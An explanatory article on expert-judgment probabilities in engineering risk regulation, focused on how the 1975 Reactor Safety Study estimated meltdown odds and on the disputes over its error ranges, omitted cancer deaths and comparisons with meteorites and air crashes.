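# Expert-judgment probabilities of rare disasters in nuclear and engineering risk regulation

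## What a probability means for a disaster that has never happened

Regulators and engineers assign probabilities to disasters that they have rarely or never seen, such as reactor meltdowns, dike failures and asteroid impacts, because they must decide beforehand how much protection to build. There are too few past cases to estimate these probabilities only by counting, as an insurer does with car crashes, so since the 1950s they have also used models and the judgment of specialists. Their main method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which the analyst lists the sequences of failures that could end in an accident, estimates how often each would occur and how much harm it would do, and adds up the results. The standard examples come from nuclear power, because the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment, pioneered the method for reactors.

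### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

Nuclear plants keep diesel generators in case the electricity grid fails. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, reports 214 generator failures in 75,452 attempts across the industry, or about one in 350. This is a frequency, which people can agree on even if they disagree about nuclear power.

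In the 1970s there was no such tally for core damage, the overheating that damages or melts a reactor's fuel. A seven-member panel that the NRC set up in 1977 to examine the Reactor Safety Study noted that no commercial reactor had yet had a core melt, the term older reports use for core damage. A probability for such an event has to be at least partly subjective, meaning that it states a person's degree of belief as a number. Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary, because they must obey the laws of probability and should converge on the observed frequency as data accumulate.

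*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) defended subjective probabilities with the example of a horse race. The odds at the start are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet over many races they match the results remarkably well. The comparison is somewhat generous to reactor engineers, because handicappers learn the result of every race within minutes and nobody gets that kind of feedback on meltdowns. But the panel also pointed out that no one had given the Reactor Safety Study a subjective probability of core melt as a whole. The experts had judged individual steps, many of a type they knew from experience. Where there was no experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, the panel thought very large errors were possible and asked for extra caution.

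Using counted frequencies also requires judgment. The NRC lecture lists station-blackout generators separately because they failed 12 times in 419 attempts, ten times as often as the main group. An analyst assessing a new generator must use engineering judgment to decide which group it resembles.

Specialists also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, so even someone who knew a generator's exact failure rate could not say which attempt to start it would fail. Epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about the rate itself, comes from lack of knowledge and could shrink as people learn more. The same quantity can involve either kind, depending on the question. The copper content of reactor welds varies randomly from weld to weld, but the copper content of one particular weld is a fixed value that somebody could in principle find out.

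To get a single probability, the analyst averages over her epistemic uncertainty, weighting each possible accident rate by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a type of reactor melts down on average once in 100 years of operation or once in 10,000. Her probability of a meltdown in the next year of operation is then about 1 in 200, and the higher rate contributes 99% of it.

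### What a clean record shows

A record without accidents is evidence of safety, but weaker than it looks. If an accident has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n when n is above about 30. Any higher accident rate would produce an accident-free record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths or no complications in their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can exclude only complication rates above about 3%.

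For reactors, the usual trial is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years. Three divided by 300 is 1 in 100, so the record excluded only rates worse than about one meltdown per 100 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, that rate would mean about one meltdown a year. Adding the US Navy's roughly 2,000 reactor-years would lower the bound to about 1 in 770, but Lewis and colleagues called the applicability of the Navy record questionable.

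For the operating record alone to support a claim that meltdowns happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, it would need to cover about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or six centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. A record of 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would barely help distinguish good reactors from mediocre ones. The chance of such a record would be 98.5% if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, and still 74% if the rate were twenty times worse, at 1 in 1,000.

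The rule also assumes that all trials are alike, but reactors differ in design and upkeep. Pooling their data gives a firmer estimate for the fleet, as the NRC lecture observes, but not necessarily for the plant under study.

### Splitting the disaster into steps

Analysts have almost no data on the whole event, so they divide it into parts they do have data on. Lewis and colleagues gave the arithmetic. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of the accident is 1 in a million. That is too small to measure directly, but each of the three failures happens often enough to study.

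Analysts organise the work with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial fault and branches forward wherever a safeguard may work or fail. A fault tree starts from one failure and traces it back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Its "and" gates join causes that must all occur, and its "or" gates join causes that are each enough alone.

Consider a plant that can lose its fuel cooling if it has no electricity. Its event tree has three steps:

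1. The plant loses its connection to the grid. Assume that this happens once in ten years.
2. Both emergency generators fail. If either one starts, the sequence ends safely.
3. The crew does not restore power before the fuel overheats. Assume a 1 in 10 chance of this.

The number for the second step comes from a small fault tree. Its top event is "both generators fail", and an "and" gate below it joins the failures of generators A and B. If the failures are independent and each generator fails at the counted rate of about 1 in 350, both fail about 8 times in a million. Multiplying the numbers for the three steps gives core damage by this route about once in 12 million reactor-years.

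The weak point is the assumption that the two generators fail independently. A flood in the room that houses both, bad fuel from a shared tank or the same maintenance mistake made twice would disable them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The fault tree shows it with an "or" gate at the top, because the pair is lost if both generators fail separately or if one shared cause disables both. Analysts must often use judgment to set the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, assumes a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for a redundant design in a worked example. That range gives the following results for the two generators.

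| Share of each generator's failures that also disables the other | Chance that both fail | Core damage by this route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 in a million | 1 in 12 million reactor-years |
| 10% | 290 in a million | 1 in 345,000 reactor-years |
| 40% | 1,140 in a million | 1 in 88,000 reactor-years |

The failure rate of a single generator is the same in every row, but the assumption about how failures are related changes the answer by a factor of 140. A third generator would cut the risk by a factor of 350 if failures are independent, but by about 2% if a tenth of failures share a cause that affects all three machines.

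A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 knocked out a variety of safety systems that the designers had treated as independent. Lewis and colleagues attributed this partly to violations of the cable-separation rules, which were meant to stop a fire in a single cable tray from disabling both a system and its backup. Five and a half hours in, the staff had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and the only pump still able to replace lost cooling water was meant for another job and too small for the long term. They repaired the valves in time. The panel was not convinced by arguments that the trees had captured every trigger of common-cause failures, such as fires, earthquakes and floods, so it concluded that the main protection had to come from guarding against the triggers themselves.

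That doubt applies to trees in general. Engineers call the issue completeness, meaning whether the analysis includes every accident route that matters. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst judged realistic. Lewis and colleagues considered full completeness conceptually impossible and asked instead for reasonable assurance that any omissions were small, which is also a judgment.

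### Why the mean exceeds the median

Analysts seldom know the inputs to a tree precisely, so they give each one a range and carry the ranges through to the result. They usually use a lognormal distribution for each range, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution suits uncertainty expressed as a factor ("ten times higher or lower") and never produces a negative rate.

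Suppose an analyst's median for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year: she thinks the true rate equally likely to lie above or below it. Suppose also that her 95th percentile, the value she is 95% sure the rate does not exceed, is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. By symmetry on the logarithmic scale her 5th percentile is 1 in 100,000. The mean, which is the average weighted by probability, does not sit in the middle of this range. A rate ten times too high adds 9 in 10,000 to the average, while a rate ten times too low takes away only 0.9. The formula is

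mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645.

A ratio of ten gives σ ≈ 1.40 and a mean of about 2.7 in 10,000. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, so over 10,000 reactor-years this analyst should expect about 2.7 core-damage accidents, not one, although she thinks it about 76% likely that the true rate is lower than her mean. The Reactor Safety Study gave medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers mistook them for means and so believed that the study predicted fewer failures than it did.

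Adding uncertainty to an estimate can make a system look safer. Britton and colleagues took a component with an estimated 50 failures per million hours and tripled the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, from 3 to 9. When they fixed the median at 50, the mean rose from 62 to 122. When they fixed the mean at 50 instead, the median fell from 40 to about 20, which shifted most of the distribution towards lower failure rates. They reported that aerospace analyses typically fix the mean, often without a strong rationale, and recommended fixing the median.

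The width of the range therefore matters as much as its centre, and experts tend to make it too narrow. According to Britton and colleagues, experts asked for their 5th and 95th percentiles are likely to give values nearer the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. If the percentiles in the reactor example were really the 25th and 75th, the mean calculated with the same formula would be about 340 times the median, or about one accident in 30 reactor-years. That figure is not credible, because 300 reactor-years without an accident are strong evidence against so high a rate. But the calculation shows how much a mean can depend on the extreme end of the range, where the expert knows least.

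### Safety claims, rankings and thresholds

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how the number is used. The most demanding use is an absolute claim, such as that reactors are safe enough because core damage will occur less than once in a given number of thousands of years. Such a claim is justified only if the tree includes every important route to core damage, the common-cause assumptions are roughly correct, and the stated range reflects the actual uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues advised against uncritically using the Reactor Safety Study's absolute values in regulation or public policy.

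They were much more favourable to ranking, in which engineers compare the routes to an accident and work on the largest contributors. The Reactor Safety Study had traced the biggest contribution to core melt in one reactor type to a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow one way only, and by 1978 the industry had dealt with it in the plants concerned. If every estimate is ten times too low, the ranking stays the same, but uneven errors can change it. The generator sequence would come near the bottom of most lists at 1 in 12 million and might come a good deal higher at 1 in 88,000.

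A regulator can set a threshold at which a probability estimate triggers action. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) describes how the agency uses risk estimates when it considers changes to a plant's licence and grades inspection findings. After an incident, NRC staff also calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement in which developers of advanced AI would model the risks and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand.

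When a risk estimate is close to a regulatory limit, the choice between median and mean can decide whether a reactor passes. Under a limit of 2 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a reactor with a median estimate of 1 in 10,000 and a mean of 2.7 in 10,000 passes by its median but fails by its mean. The regulator has to specify which figure counts, and may well want other grounds for the decision too. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, argued that risk numbers complement traditional safety methods and that peer review is an essential part of producing them.

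## How the 1975 Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a meltdown

Before the Reactor Safety Study, the US government had estimates of how much harm a reactor accident could do, but no estimate it trusted of how likely an accident was. This was awkward for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in 1975.

### Why the Atomic Energy Commission ordered the study

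The best-known estimate of harm was WASH-740, a 1957 report by Brookhaven National Laboratory. Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would help compensate victims of a reactor accident, and wanted to know how large the losses could be. Brookhaven estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The AEC polled experts on the probability and put it at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that WASH-740 became a favourite of opponents of nuclear power.

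In a 1965 update, the estimated death toll for the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 because reactors had grown. With very little operating data, a contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, a limit that would allow two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered these estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

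Engineers had relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the fuel. In 1966 they recognised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through the building. From then on, the argument that reactors were safe depended on meltdowns being improbable.

Several parts of the government put political pressure on the AEC. Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements. The AEC's stated reason was that their probability was about one in 100 million. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in those statements. By December the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were also pressing for the accident study.

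In March 1972 the AEC approached an outsider, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who interviewed him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" One commissioner, James Ramey, opposed any estimate of deaths until Rasmussen showed he could estimate probabilities. Rasmussen persuaded him in May 1973 with a rough calculation based on ruptures of the reactor vessel. He put the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million, and the chance of a worst case with 1,400 early deaths at one in 10 billion years. He had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock calls the estimate more judgment than method.

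### The method, step by step

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail: Surry 1, a pressurised-water reactor, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling-water reactor. Each was the largest of its type about to start operating.

The team first identified where radioactivity is held in a plant and concluded that only melting fuel could release a large amount. That narrowed the search to two kinds of initiating event. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe, valve or vessel breaks and the cooling water escapes. A transient is a disturbance, such as the loss of outside power, that upsets the balance between heat production and cooling. It often requires the reactor to shut down, but the fuel still needs cooling afterward because radioactive decay continues to produce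 heat.

The team drew an event tree for each important initiating event. The study's simplified example starts with a large pipe break and branches on whether each of four things works: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the building's air, and the containment. Each can work or fail, which gives 16 sequences. But none of the other systems can operate without power, so about half of the sequences are impossible and can be removed. The team had planned to use fault trees alone, but these could not handle the interactions among safety systems, so it borrowed the event tree from business, where managers used it to lay out decisions.

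The analysts then used fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail. Emergency equipment, for instance, needs alternating current for energy and direct current for its controls. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unavailable, the equipment has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of lacking power. When the analysts had no figure for a system, they divided it into parts, such as the grid and the diesel generators, and kept dividing until they reached components with a failure record. They also included operator errors and maintenance.

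Many of the failure records came from other industries. The team gave each failure rate a range, and a computer carried these ranges through the fault tree. The study argued that imprecise data mattered less here than in ordinary reliability work, because an estimate of a very small risk could be wrong by a factor of ten or more and still be useful. That argument is reasonable for deciding whether a risk is large or negligible, but much less so for deciding whether a plant meets a numerical limit.

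The trees produced thousands of sequences. The team first analysed many of them with simple, pessimistic assumptions, then reanalysed those that still looked important. It calculated how the fuel would melt, how the containment would fail and how much radioactivity would escape, and sorted the sequences into release categories by size and type. A few sequences accounted for most of the probability in each category.

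In the last stage, a consequence model tracked the radioactive cloud downwind and estimated deaths, illnesses and property damage. The team ran 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population, using weather records from reactor sites, census data and an evacuation model based on emergencies that did not involve reactors. It then multiplied the probabilities by 100, the number of reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

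### One sequence with its numbers

The check-valve problem at Surry is one sequence the study analyzed this way. The reactor's cooling system runs at very high pressure, but part of the emergency cooling system has pipes designed for only 600 pounds per square inch. Check valves in series separate the two. If one valve fails open and the other then breaks, reactor water rushes backwards into the weaker pipes and can burst them. The reactor then loses both its cooling water and one of the systems that should replace it. Part of the low-pressure piping is also outside the containment, so radioactivity could escape even if the containment building stayed intact.

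The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) traced the numbers while reviewing the draft report of August 1974:

| Step | Value in the draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One valve fails open | 2.6 in 1,000 per year | Rate at which such valves leak, because there was no record of their failing open |
| The disc in the other valve disintegrates | 8.8 in 100,000 per year | Rate at which valve bodies rupture, because there was no record for discs |
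| The low-pressure pipes burst | Certain | Assumption |
| The remaining pumps fail to cool the core | Certain | Assumption |
| Core melt by this route | 4 in a million per reactor-year | Calculated |

The two rates multiply to only about 0.2 in a million. But a valve that has failed open can go unnoticed for years, and the chance that the other valve breaks in the meantime grows each year. The resulting probability was about a fifteenth of the draft's total for core melt.

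The staff thought the result was much too high. They suspected that substituting leaks for valves stuck open had alone inflated it by a factor of 10 to 100, because leaks are far more common. They also pointed out that the low-pressure pipes had a safety margin and might hold, and that other emergency equipment might well keep the core cool. These are good engineering arguments, but they are also judgments, because the staff did not have the missing failure records either.

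### Where judgment entered

The team used judgment in individual steps of the calculation rather than to guess the overall probability, most often by substituting one record for another, as with the valves. For pipe breaks, it used experience from oil refineries, chemical works and conventional power stations. It assumed that 5% of a plant's piping, about 8,500 feet, could cause a large loss of coolant if it ruptured. For the reactor vessel, it adopted failure rates that the AEC's staff and advisory committee had deliberately set high.

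Judgments about how far failures depend on one another had larger effects, and in one case changed an estimate by a factor of 100 with the same error rate. Surry had three parallel sets of pumps for auxiliary feedwater, which removes heat from the reactor when the normal supply fails. After each monthly test, a worker might leave a set's two valves closed. The draft put the chance of this at 1 in 100 for one set, and the chance that nobody would notice on an inspection round at one third. If the three errors were independent, the probability that all six valves were closed would be about 0.3 in a million. The team assumed that a worker who makes the mistake once is likely to repeat it, and arrived at 30 in a million. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff accepted the 1 in 100 but estimated 3 in a million. They argued that the worker would be less likely to repeat the error on the third pump,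 which runs on steam, because it looks different and has a different test.

The team also had to guess at some of the physics of a meltdown. There was little experimental evidence on whether molten fuel falling into water would cause a steam explosion violent enough to break the containment, and the staff called the probability for this necessarily somewhat arbitrary. For the draft, the team calculated releases only for large pipe breaks and judged which of these releases the other accident sequences would resemble. After a commenter questioned this, the team calculated the others directly, which provided a rare check on its judgment and showed that it was mostly right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) records one exception, a transient in the boiling-water reactor, for which the releases of important elements rose by between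 50% and a factor of three.

For sabotage the team found no convincing way to estimate a probability, so the totals leave it out.

### The results

The final report put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It estimated that most core melts would kill nobody within the first year or so. The table shows the report's figures for a single reactor and the corresponding figures for 100.

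| Outcome | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the largest number calculated | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

Therefore, only about one in 150 core melts would cause ten or more early deaths. These counts exclude cancers that appear later. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the team expected about 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, in an exposed population of 10 million. That population would normally have 17,000 cancers a year. The report's summary compared the early deaths with those from air crashes, meteorites and other hazards, and this comparison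 became notorious.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report gave an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction for the probabilities of these accidents and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths. For core melt, the factor of 5 gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. At the upper bound, 100 reactors would have an average of one meltdown every 40 years. The AEC's staff had complained that the draft stated the uncertainty of its risk results without showing any calculation, and Lewis and colleagues later judged that the report greatly understated its error bands.

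The staff also objected to using medians, which they thought made the results too optimistic by a factor of about two. If the factor of 5 marks the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,000 for core melt.

The figures for 100 reactors assume that Surry and Peach Bottom can represent all the others. Rasmussen's team expected this to overstate the risk, because safety requirements had become stricter since engineers began designing the two plants in 1966. It also warned against extending the results beyond 100 reactors or about five years. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff replied that only a detailed study of a plant could establish its risk, and listed ways in which the two plants were unusual, including the pipe layout at Surry that made the check-valve sequence possible. Multiplying by 100 counts that layout's risk at plants that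 may not have had it, and leaves out weaknesses specific to plants that nobody had examined.

The AEC's leaders had hoped for a reassuring number, which is a reason to be suspicious of the study, but they did not get one for core melt. The draft put the chance at about 1 in 17,000, and Wellock writes that this ended regulators' fixation on "one in a million". The estimates of harm were reassuring, though less so in the finished study than in Rasmussen's early calculation. He had put the chance of an accident with 1,400 deaths at one in 10 billion years, while the final report gave one in 100 million for 1,000 or more deaths.

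### Small leaks, transients and human error

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and in 1972 the AEC held contentious hearings on whether emergency cooling would work after one. Rasmussen's team found that large breaks contributed less to the probability of a meltdown than small leaks, transients and human errors did.

Transients lead to more meltdowns than large pipe breaks mostly because they happen more often. The draft estimated that a large pipe would break about once in 10,000 years at a given plant, whereas a plant had about ten transients a year, including a few planned shutdowns. Transients therefore require the safety systems about 100,000 times as often. Even if those systems almost always work, their rare failures after transients would cause more meltdowns than large breaks would. Most transients were unimportant, and the ones that mattered involved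 the loss of outside power or of the plant's normal means of removing heat.

Like other rankings, this finding is more reliable than the absolute figure of 1 in 20,000. The AEC's staff accepted it. They also thought the draft had overstated the frequency of large breaks by a factor of at least ten, which, if correct, would strengthen the finding. Yet in 1978 Lewis and colleagues found that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected it.

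### What the regulatory staff thought the draft had missed

The AEC's staff called the draft a significant breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low. They believed that the draft substantially overstated the probability of core melt and understated some of the consequences. For example, they thought molten fuel might get through the bottom of the reactor vessel in 15 minutes, where the draft assumed an hour, and that more plutonium and other hard-to-vaporise material might escape.

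The staff's more serious criticism was that the draft was incomplete. The draft had dismissed earthquakes as insignificant. It put the yearly probability of shaking stronger than a plant's design level at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the probability that shaking at that level would cause a meltdown at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. At the high end of both ranges, earthquakes would cause a meltdown once in 100,000 years, a sixth of the draft's total rate from all other causes. The staff thought that a better treatment of ground shaking would raise the estimated probability of damaging earthquakes about fivefold, which would bring the high-end figure close to that total. But they also expected a properly designed plant to melt down in no more than 1 in 100 earthquakes of the design level. The draft did not include the analysis needed to determine whether earthquakes were a minor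 contributor or one of the largest.

The staff also found that the draft did not properly cover common-cause failures from design and manufacturing errors. Such failures had already happened in the systems that shut reactors down, so the staff believed the calculated reliability of those systems was too high. And they asked whether anyone had considered a fire in a cable room.

They wrote this in November 1974, four months before the Browns Ferry fire.

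Rasmussen's team received about 1,800 pages of comments on the draft from about 90 organisations and individuals, and revised the report. The estimates of an accident's consequences changed most. The estimate of later cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had used a wrong value for how quickly radioactive caesium disappears from the environment. The estimated area from which people would have to move grew tenfold. The probability of core melt fell slightly, from 6 to 5 in 100,000, after the team corrected some minor errors. The team also added a calculation for large electrical fires like the one at Browns Ferry and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of the comments, concluded that such fires had no significant effect on the results.

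## Comparing reactor accidents with meteorites and air crashes

According to Lewis and colleagues, the public and policymakers read the Reactor Safety Study's 12-page Executive Summary far more widely than any other part of it. The summary compared the calculated risk from 100 reactors with the risks of air crashes, hurricanes and meteorites, and concluded that the reactor risk was relatively small. Within a year and a half, a congressional committee chairman asked the NRC to have it rewritten.

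### The curves and the press release

The summary's best-known graphs show exceedance probabilities, here the chance per year of an event that kills at least a given number of people. One graph covers man-made accidents and the other natural disasters, and both include a line for 100 reactors near the bottom. The team could estimate the hurricane curve by counting past storms. Five US hurricanes in 73 years had killed 400 people or more, so the curve passes through 400 deaths at about 1 in 15 per year. A table in the summary gives some of the same figures. The last column of the table below, drawn from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report, shows where the estimates for the largest events came from.

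| Event in the US | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths | Basis for the largest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years | Estimate for crashes into crowds, as at a stadium |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years | Extrapolation from US fires, the worst of which killed 602 |
| Explosion | Once in 16 years | Once in 120 years | World record, halved for the US share |
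| Toxic gas release | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years | Model of ruptured chlorine tank cars |
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years | US record since 1900 |
| Meteorite | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a million years | Calculation for the whole world, scaled to US land area |
| 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a million years | The study's own trees and consequence model |

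The summary concluded from the graphs that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The ratio depends on which hazards one includes. The four man-made hazards in the table together cause accidents with 1,000 or more deaths about 15,000 times as often as the reactors do, but toxic gas alone causes them only 1,000 times as often.

The summary also put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year. The team had calculated that 100 reactors would cause an average of 0.003 early deaths a year, all within about 25 miles of a plant, and divided that by the 15 million people who lived within that distance. The same table gave the risk of death by lightning as one in 2 million and in a motor vehicle accident as one in 4,000.

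The NRC announced the final report on 30 October 1975. Its press release survives in the notes to a policy statement that a later chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The release repeated the one-in-5-billion figure but dropped the qualification about large numbers of deaths from the other claim, saying only that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents". It quoted the chairman at the time, who called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". Its only statement about later illness was that the extra cases, apart from thyroid nodules, would be hard to detect after an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year.

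### The deaths that the curves left out

The curves counted only people who would die within about a year of the accident. The axis was labeled "Fatalities", and the restriction appeared in a footnote. Several reviewers of the draft had asked for the label "early fatalities", and Lewis and colleagues called the lack of response egregious.

The team left long-term deaths out of its curves for consistency, because it had no data on them for other kinds of disaster. This hardly affects the figures for air crashes, which kill nearly all their victims at once, but it removes almost all the deaths from reactor accidents. According to the main report, accidents at 100 reactors would cause an average of 0.07 cancer deaths a year, continuing for about 30 years after an accident. Each year of operation would therefore cause about two cancer deaths on average, against 0.003 early deaths, so the curves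 showed about one death in 700.

The comparison with meteorites also no longer holds when cancer deaths are counted. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year for 100 reactors, the main report's tables give less than one early death but 170 cancer deaths a year, or about 5,000 over 30 years. So the chance of an accident that eventually kills 1,000 people is at least 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times what the curve shows. The summary's figure for air crashes is at most five times higher than that.

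The average risk is still small, since two deaths a year is very few beside the 115,000 accidental deaths that the study counted in the United States. A cancer decades later also usually shortens life by less than an early death does, and Lewis and colleagues thought that the two should not simply be added together. But they considered it equally incorrect to omit the cancers. Two deaths a year across the whole population gives the average American an annual risk of about one in 100 million of a fatal cancer from a reactor accident, which is 50 times the figure that the press release gave for people living near a plant.

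The summary did discuss cancers in its text, but it compared them with the number that would normally occur among the people exposed, while it compared early deaths with deaths in other accidents. The extra 170 cancers a year are 1% of the normal number and would be hard to notice. By the same standard, air travel would also be negligible, because it killed 1,778 of the roughly 1.9 million Americans who died in 1969.

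The graphs showed contaminated land only as a dollar cost. The study estimated that the largest accidents might force people to leave 290 square miles and require decontamination of about 3,200. The summary included the cost of both in a curve for property damage, and reported that other events were about 1,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to cause comparable dollar losses. This comparison doesn't distinguish a town that people have to abandon from one that they can rebuild after a fire.

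### Calculated risks beside counted ones

Much of each non-nuclear curve came from historical records, but the upper ends, where the comparison with a reactor catastrophe mattered most, often came from models or extrapolation. Chlorine railway accidents had killed one person in 50 years, yet the toxic-gas curve extended beyond 1,000 deaths. For 20 large dams with many people living below them, the team used a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per dam per year and an even chance that a failure would kill 10,000 people, which gives one such disaster every 1,000 years on average. Reviewers asked the team to mark where each curve changed from experience to extrapolation, but it did not, so a reader could easily assume a whole curve was based on historical records.

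The notes under the graphs gave error ranges, but these were not comparable. For the largest disaster on record, the study said the true frequency might be 5 times higher or 20 times lower than the estimate, because a rate cannot be estimated precisely from a single occurrence. For reactors it gave a factor of 5 in either direction. The stated range for a nuclear catastrophe that had never happened was therefore no wider than the range for the worst recorded hurricane. The hurricane range came from a standard formula for counting error, while the reactor range also had to cover uncertain failure rates, missing accident routes and errors in a model of radioactive clouds.

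A large error would undermine some of the summary's claims but not others. If the estimate for reactor accidents with 1,000 early deaths were 100 times too low, such accidents would still be 50 times rarer than fires that deadly. But they would be 100 times more frequent than meteorite disasters, and the ratio of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

Officials had used looser comparisons before the final report came out. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016), describes how Dixy Lee Ray, chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, presented the first estimates to Congress in 1974. To make them easy to grasp, she said that a major accident was about as likely as a poker player getting four of a kind twice. Critics objected that poker odds are known far better than the odds of a reactor accident. Poker odds can be calculated from the composition of the deck.

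### From a small risk to an acceptable one

The summary said that it did not judge whether the risk was acceptable and left that to a broader segment of society. But Lewis and colleagues found that it and two chapters of the main report presented their conclusions in a way that suggested the risk was acceptable. They also thought it inappropriate to judge reactors by accident risk alone, because radioactive waste, costs and the spread of nuclear weapons mattered too.

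The study had already addressed one objection, that people choose to drive or fly but do not choose to live with a reactor. It estimated that even an extremely careful person could not reduce the total risk of accidental death much below 6 in a million per year. The calculated risk of early death from reactors was 30,000 times smaller. This answers the objection fairly well, at least for early deaths. But it does not show that people should accept an additional risk, which depends on what they get in return and what the alternatives are. The useful comparison is with other ways of producing electricity, because those are the alternatives to reactors. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government commission risk assessments of them.

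### The backlash and the defence

*Reactor safety study (wash-1400)* (1976), an Environmental Protection Agency review of the study, found several significant areas in which the study's final report was deficient or rested on unjustified assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Thirteen people worked on this 200-page review. Part of it examined the study's treatment of quality assurance, as a test case of how the study team had handled problems that might cast doubt on reactor safety.

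Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, held hearings in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the agency to have a group that included critics write a new summary. He argued that the existing one gave a misleading impression of how certain and comprehensive the study's conclusions were. The NRC declined because the summary represented the views of the team that wrote it, and a second version would not change that. Instead, it set up the panel under Harold Lewis, and in January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It also told its staff that any future comparison using the study's overall results must indicate their wide uncertainty.

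A few days later, several participants appeared on public television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. Udall complained that supporters of nuclear power had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson law, which limited the industry's liability for accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission had told Congress in 1972 that the study would inform its recommendations on that law. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the presentation slanted but did not think the study was dishonest. He said the uncertainties were so large that reactors might or might not be unsafe.

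The broadcast also showed how people had understood the comparison. The presenter, Jim Lehrer, told viewers that the study had found a serious nuclear accident about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years. That figure applied only to accidents with 1,000 or more early deaths. The study put the chance of a core melt somewhere among 100 reactors at 1 in 200 per year, which is 5,000 times higher.

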